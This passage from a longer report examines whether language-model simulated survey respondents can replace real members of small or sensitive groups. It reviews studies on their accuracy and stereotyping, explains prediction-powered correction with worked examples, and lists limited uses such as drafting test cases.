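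It is less clear whether discussion makes people's preferences more stable. The second round of ratings in STELA could show that people had changed their minds, but not that the change would last. A confident speaker or a leading question from the moderator can produce agreement that disappears after the discussion. To test this, researchers could ask 20 members to judge the same letters privately before a discussion and again a month later, with some of the wording changed, and compare their judgments with those of 20 members who did not take part in the discussion. None of the projects described here did such a follow-up, so the stronger argument for deliberation is that it collects people's reasons.

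## Can a simulated member stand in for a real one?

Even 20 volunteers can be hard to find, so a developer may be tempted to have a language model answer in their place. Researchers call a model prompted in this way a synthetic respondent. It can answer any number of questions and has no diagnosis of its own that could leak. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) explain in *When Synthetic Users Fail* that it can in principle approximate in minutes a survey that takes months and thousands of dollars. Article 4a of the AI Act gives developers another reason to try synthetic respondents, because they must rule out synthetic data before relying on the article to use sensitive data.

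Unlike the artificial comparisons described earlier, which came from real people's choices, a synthetic respondent doesn't need any members at all.

### How the simulation works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people with a rare disease would let an assistant bring up their diagnosis unprompted. The simulation has five steps:

1. The developer writes profiles, such as "a 52-year-old teacher in Ohio with a rare muscle disease", in proportions that match the group.
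2. A prompt gives the model one profile and the question, and tells it to answer as that person.
3. The model answers several times, or states a probability for each option.
4. The developer averages the answers over all the profiles.
5. As a check, the developer compares the result with a survey of real people.

A more detailed version, known as a digital twin, also gives the model a real person's answers to other questions.

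Asking a model for a group's overall result may work better than having it play individual members. When researchers at the survey platform Prolific tried to reproduce the answers of 996 Americans, giving the model demographic profiles tripled the error compared with asking it for the overall result, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

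### From the whole public to small groups

Simulations can come close on questions that pollsters often ask. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns of the polling company Verasight report that one system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The Pew Research Center built digital twins of its own survey panel, and Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins did a poor job, especially for Republicans and Black adults. The twins' average error was about 12 points across nearly 300 questions, according to Hou and Wang's review of the field, *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026).

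Simulated answers tend to be less accurate for smaller groups. Verasight's first experiment, *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), gave models the traits of real survey participants. The best model was about four points off for the whole population. The average error was about eight points for the main demographic groups and reached 15 for Black respondents (FlowingData, *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling*, 2025). For the smallest groups it could reach 30 points (Morris and Leff, *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, 2026). Some of that may be error in the real survey. A group that makes up 1% of a 1,500-person survey has only 15 respondents, so its real answers have a margin of error of about 25 points.

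*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) avoids much of this problem by looking only at differences that the real data clearly support. In its main test, 11 language models received eight earlier answers and 15 demographic details for each of 1,000 members of a Pew panel, then predicted that person's answers to other questions. For comparison, the researchers fitted an ordinary statistical model to other panel members' real answers to the same questions. The table shows how many of 1,281 real differences between groups each approach reproduced.

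| Type of question | Typical language model | Statistical model fitted to real answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 82% |
| People's circumstances, such as savings and debts | 76% | 92% |
| People's attitudes | 22% | 77% |

The language models did worst on religion and, in a second survey, on ethnic origin. For example, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the 11 models had atheists more likely to say so. Both groups are large and often written about, so the models would probably do no better for a religion with a few thousand members, though the study didn't test this.

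The models also relied heavily on the demographic label. When the researchers paired each person's earlier answers with someone else's profile, the predictions mostly followed the profile. Predicted ownership of investments outside a retirement account differed by 51 points between people described as earning $100,000 or more and those described as earning $30,000–50,000. Grouping the same predictions by actual income reduced the gap to two points. A simulated patient may therefore reflect what the model associates with the disease more than what a particular patient has said.

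Other studies find the opposite error: models exaggerate differences between groups. Chen and colleagues tested four models on two large surveys. Political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in simulated answers. Pew's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* also found exaggerated differences. The studies used different questions and prompts, and models may overstate divisions prominent in their training text while missing others. For a small group, an error that could go either way is worse than a consistent bias, because a developer can't adjust for an error without knowing its direction.

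### An outsider's picture

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked whether models describe groups as their members do or as outsiders imagine them. Their paper, *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they thought a member of another group would. Four models then answered the same questions as members of these groups.

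When models played non-binary people and were asked what it is like to belong to the group, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 16 of 24 comparisons. For people with impaired vision, it was 18 of 24. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration while playing a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the faces of people at the border. The researchers think this happens because web text seldom identifies its author's background, and text that names a group is often written by someone outside it.

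The models also made members too similar to one another. In 100 answers, GPT-4 usually covered only three of five possible positions. Its non-binary characters repeatedly complained that people ignored their pronouns, while real participants described more varied experiences, including using both "he" and "they". Making the output more random turned the text into nonsense before it restored the variety. Identifying a simulated person by a typical name instead of a demographic label often brought answers closer to those of real Black men and women, but this wouldn't work for people with a rare disease, because no name indicates that someone has one.

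Real members of a group often disagree about chatbot responses too. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's responses. Among raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning, agreement on whether a response was toxic was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A simulation that repeats one typical view would hide most of this disagreement.

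Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found no clear outsider effect when models judged whether a message was toxic or rewrote it more positively. This is also encouraging, because these tasks are more like rating a chatbot's answers than responding to open questions about someone's life. But the test covered only race and gender, and identity made little difference to the answers. Simulation may work best where group membership hardly affects the answers, and in those cases a developer could use the general panel instead.

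### Do newer models and richer profiles help?

The models in that study date from 2023. *Necessary for What?* also tested GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, but the best of its 14 models reproduced only about 60% of the real differences. Where it compared two sizes of the same model family, the larger one reproduced 6 to 18 points more. In Chen and colleagues' tests, however, the larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest. Simulations can therefore improve, but model size alone isn't a reason to trust a simulation of a small group.

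Simulations can be much more accurate when they have more information about each person. Hou and Wang describe a study by Park and colleagues of 1,052 American adults. With demographic details alone, the simulations matched 60.4% of people's survey answers. Adding an interview and other survey answers raised this to 72.8%, not far below the 79.5% of answers that people repeated when asked again. Kinzinger (2026) reached 78.8% with twins based on detailed records from a German household survey. But in Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, extra detail sometimes made the results less accurate.

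Detailed twins also give up the main privacy advantage, because each one needs a real member's record. In the Pew sample, four demographic details singled out 0.1% of participants and eight survey answers singled out 18%, but all twelve together singled out 90%. Twins could still spare members some repeated questions each time a developer trains a new model. The members would have to consent, and their organisation could run the twins on its own computers.

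### The answers needed for a check are the missing ones

A developer can test a simulation of the general public against existing polls, but small populations usually have no such polls. Hou and Wang point out that two populations can have identical profiles and still answer differently, so a developer can't tell from the profiles which population the simulation resembles.

Generating more simulated answers doesn't correct the model's error. In one example, 45% of real people would say yes, but yes makes up 50% of the model's answers. With 100 simulated answers, a standard 95% confidence interval contains the true figure 81% of the time. With 1,000, it does so only 11% of the time, because the interval gets narrower around the wrong number.

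Checking one simulated answer to within ten percentage points takes about 96 members, and the developer could use those members' real answers instead. Checking therefore saves effort only if accuracy on some questions predicts accuracy on others, which Verasight's results show is a risky assumption. A simulation's accuracy on presidential approval is weak evidence that it can predict whether patients want a chatbot to mention their illness.

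The errors that *Necessary for What?* found on religion and ethnic origin should help a developer who has to show under Article 4a that synthetic data isn't enough, but the developer would still have to show that simulation fails for the particular bias being investigated.

### Correcting a simulation with real answers

A few real members can't validate every simulated answer, but they can correct an average. One method is prediction-powered inference. The developer asks some members a question and simulates answers for the same people, which shows how far off the simulation is. The developer then simulates answers for further members whose profiles are available and adjusts the result:

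$$\text{estimate} = \lambda \bar{f}_{\text{others}} + \big(\bar{y} - \lambda \bar{f}_{\text{asked}}\big)$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the actual share of yes answers among the members asked. The simulated shares are $\bar{f}_{\text{asked}}$ for those members and $\bar{f}_{\text{others}}$ for the rest, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the simulation gets.

Suppose a patient organisation asks 100 members whether an assistant may mention their diagnosis, and 50% say yes. The simulation predicts 68% for these 100 and 70% for another 900. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the estimate is:

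$$0.9 \times 70\% + (50\% - 0.9 \times 68\%) = 51.8\%$$

The simulation was 18 points too high, and the real answers correct nearly all of that error. If simulated and real answers have a correlation of 0.6, as in Hou and Wang's example with the same numbers of people, the margin of error falls from 9.8 points to 8.1. The 100 real answers then give the same precision as about 148 would without the simulation.

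If the simulation is useless, the best $\lambda$ is zero and the estimate is just the members' own answers. More generally, with $n$ real answers, $M$ further profiles and a correlation of $\rho$, Hou and Wang's formula for the error implies that the real answers are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2/(1 + n/M)}$$

The table applies this to 50 members.

| Correlation between simulated and real answers | Worth with 150 further profiles | Worth with unlimited profiles |
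|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 68 | 78 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 139 |

Real gains may be near the bottom of this range. In a dietary survey that Hou and Wang describe, a well-tuned correction was equivalent to having about 14% more real answers, which would be seven more people in a group of 50. Using the simulation at full strength ($\lambda = 1$) made the estimate less precise than using the real answers alone. Hou and Wang also found no evidence across different surveys that the resulting confidence intervals are reliable for small groups.

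The correction for a group has to be based on data from that group. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) notes that some corrections improve the overall figure while making subgroups worse. For example, a simulation might be 10 points too high for the majority and 20 points too low for a small group. Subtracting 10 points from every estimate would fix the majority's figure but leave the small group's 30 points too low.

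The method also assumes that the members asked are a random sample. If all the volunteers are openly trans, as in the earlier example, their answers correct the simulation only towards the views of openly trans users. Finally, the further profiles must belong to real members, and simulating the same person again doesn't add one. A small population may have few profiles, or its members may not want to share them.

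A developer can avoid the shortage of profiles by sampling letters instead of people. Suppose it has 10,000 letters that an assistant wrote for trans users and wants to know how many reveal too much. A language model judges all of them, and a panel of trans members judges a random 100. If the model's verdicts and the panel's have a correlation of 0.8, combining them gives an estimate about as precise as 270 panel verdicts alone would. No member's profile goes into a prompt. The estimate represents only the members on the panel.

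### What simulation is still good for

A model can draft test cases for real members to judge, as STELA's researchers did when they generated conversations for their focus groups. The model doesn't have to pose as a member. In three brainstorming tasks, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson got at least as wide a range of answers from prompts based on hobbies, personality types or even star signs as from prompts based on sensitive identities. A developer could have a model write 200 varied requests for a cover letter, then let trans members discard the implausible ones and add what is missing.

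Simulated answers can also expose an ambiguous question before anyone asks 50 patients to answer it. Hou and Wang recommend following up any such problem in interviews with real people. But a developer shouldn't use the simulated answers to decide how many patients to recruit. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found them too consistent and too narrow in range, so a study planned around them is likely to recruit too few people.

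Made-up answers are also useful for rehearsing a study, where they don't need to be accurate. A patient organisation could use them to check that its privacy noise, secure aggregation and deletion all work before any member takes part.

The case for simulating members is strongest when taking part would hurt them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept that developers may sometimes want to use simulations to spare participants distressing material. In the South Korean red-teaming study, for example, a model could have produced many of the cruder attacks. Members could then have reviewed a short selection of the chatbot's replies, after a warning, and suggested attacks that only someone from the group would think of.
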